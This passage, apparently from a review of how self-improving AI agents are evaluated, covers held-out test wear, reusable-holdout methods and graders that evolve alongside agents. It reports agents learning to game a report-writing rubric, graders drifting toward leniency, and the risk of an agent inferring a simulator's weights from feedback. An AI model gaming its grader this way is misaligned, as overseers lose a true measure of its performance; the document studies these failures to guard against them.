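The total number of notes can also be misleading. Only six of the 200 were positive for brain fog, so a designer can use only those six to estimate how often the clinical classifier missed it.

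Small test suites can reveal large failures, such as the contract agents' drop of 15 cases out of 47 when they lost access to the old results, but they miss a slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers performance by two points, detecting any one of those drops takes about 2,900 shared cases when the versions before and after the update disagree on 15% of them. Detecting the total loss of 20 points by comparing the latest version with the original takes only about 50 cases if the two disagree on 30% of them. Keeping the original version for comparison therefore makes it possible to detect gradual drift with a small suite.

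The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* receives a warning when its sample is too small to support a conclusion, and any difference within two standard errors is labelled as noise. Without these checks, the agent would test a few tasks and treat chance results as meaningful. It also tunes its edits on per-step measures, such as the share of steps without an action, because these are much more precise than the share of tasks completed. The agent then has to check task completion separately, since reducing idle steps might not help it finish more tasks.

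### How a held-out check wears out

A check can have enough cases for one comparison but too few for a hundred. Suppose it contains 400 cases, and 100 candidates all have a true pass rate of 70%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 5.8 points better than it is, as in the optimizer's curse. On 400 new cases, it would probably score about 70%.

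After enough rounds, the held-out cases in effect become training data, even if the agent never sees them. Each round tends to accept edits that suit those particular cases, and the next edit builds on them.

Two papers from 2015 propose ways to slow this wear by limiting what the check reveals. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard releases a new score only after a clear improvement. *The Reusable Holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, compares the agent's result on the cases it works with to its result on the held-out cases. If the two are close, the agent receives only the result from its own cases, so it learns very little about the held-out ones. If they differ, it receives the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

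That method suits an agent whose own estimates are usually about right. An agent that overrates its work would keep triggering the second kind of answer and could soon exhaust the budget. The designers would then need new cases.

Agents may do nearly as well when they see less feedback. Park and Choi repeated their web experiment with feedback that said only whether the system had kept the edit. The final sign-up count averaged 110, compared with 113 when the agent also saw the numbers. Three runs of each is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the study in which Claude-based research agents did as well with a single bit of feedback as with full scores. Park and Choi also warn that over a long run, an agent could work out the simulator's weights from the numbers.

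A second held-out set that is not used to accept changes can show when the first has gone wrong. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, such a set revealed the sealed audit's apparent mistake in the long Breakout run.

### Graders that change along with the agent

Some researchers revise the grader during the run. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note that most searches for self-improving agents assume a fixed standard, and propose evolving agents and graders together. But the two may drift together, with the grader becoming easier to satisfy as the agent learns to satisfy it.

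Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, guard against this drift with a small, fixed reference set. Their grader combines small programs that each detect one kind of fault. A search revises the combination to agree with ten reference items and with the consensus on a larger number of unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the grader on other reference items that the search never uses.

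Ten items are very few for testing a grader. A grader that answers yes or no at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a search through 1,000 such graders would have about a 62% chance of finding at least one that did. The consensus and the separate audit are needed to rule out these lucky matches.

In coding, database queries and report writing, agents trained with the evolving grader achieved 88% to 110% of the held-out improvement they made with correct answers or the best available rubric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the grader to the reference items, it evolved into one that detected nothing useful.

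The safeguards didn't prevent every exploit. In report writing, where there were no correct answers, the agents learned to game the rubric. An independent judge detected this, and adding one more fault detector repaired the grader. Another judge then rated the new reports above the originals in 77% of the pairs where it didn't call a tie. That figure depends on a model's ratings, so it is weaker evidence than the results on code and database queries.

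A grader's improvement can be too small to distinguish from chance. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) revised a judge's rubric until the judge's verdicts agreed better with the recorded outcomes of customer-service tasks, then froze it. On new tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a standard judge. They present this as the main benefit, but the difference is only three attempts. If the two judges were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same judge a quarter of the time.

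The tasks can also change while the standard for a correct answer stays fixed. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The benchmark became harder as the agents improved. An agent couldn't benefit from a lenient grader, because Lean accepts only valid proofs, but it could still become too specialised in the current problems.

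The share of held-out problems solved rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% for one from the 15th generation. Agents selected from a run with a fixed set of 76 tasks did less well, because later changes mostly preserved solutions to the same problems. Progress with the changing benchmark was uneven. One second-generation agent solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, but a ninth-generation agent solved only 11.9%, slightly fewer than the first agent. This couldn't be seen from its high score on the current benchmark. The researchers also used the held-out problems to pick the strongest agent, so 45.1% is probably a little too high, but selection among a few agents can't explain a rise of more than 30 points.
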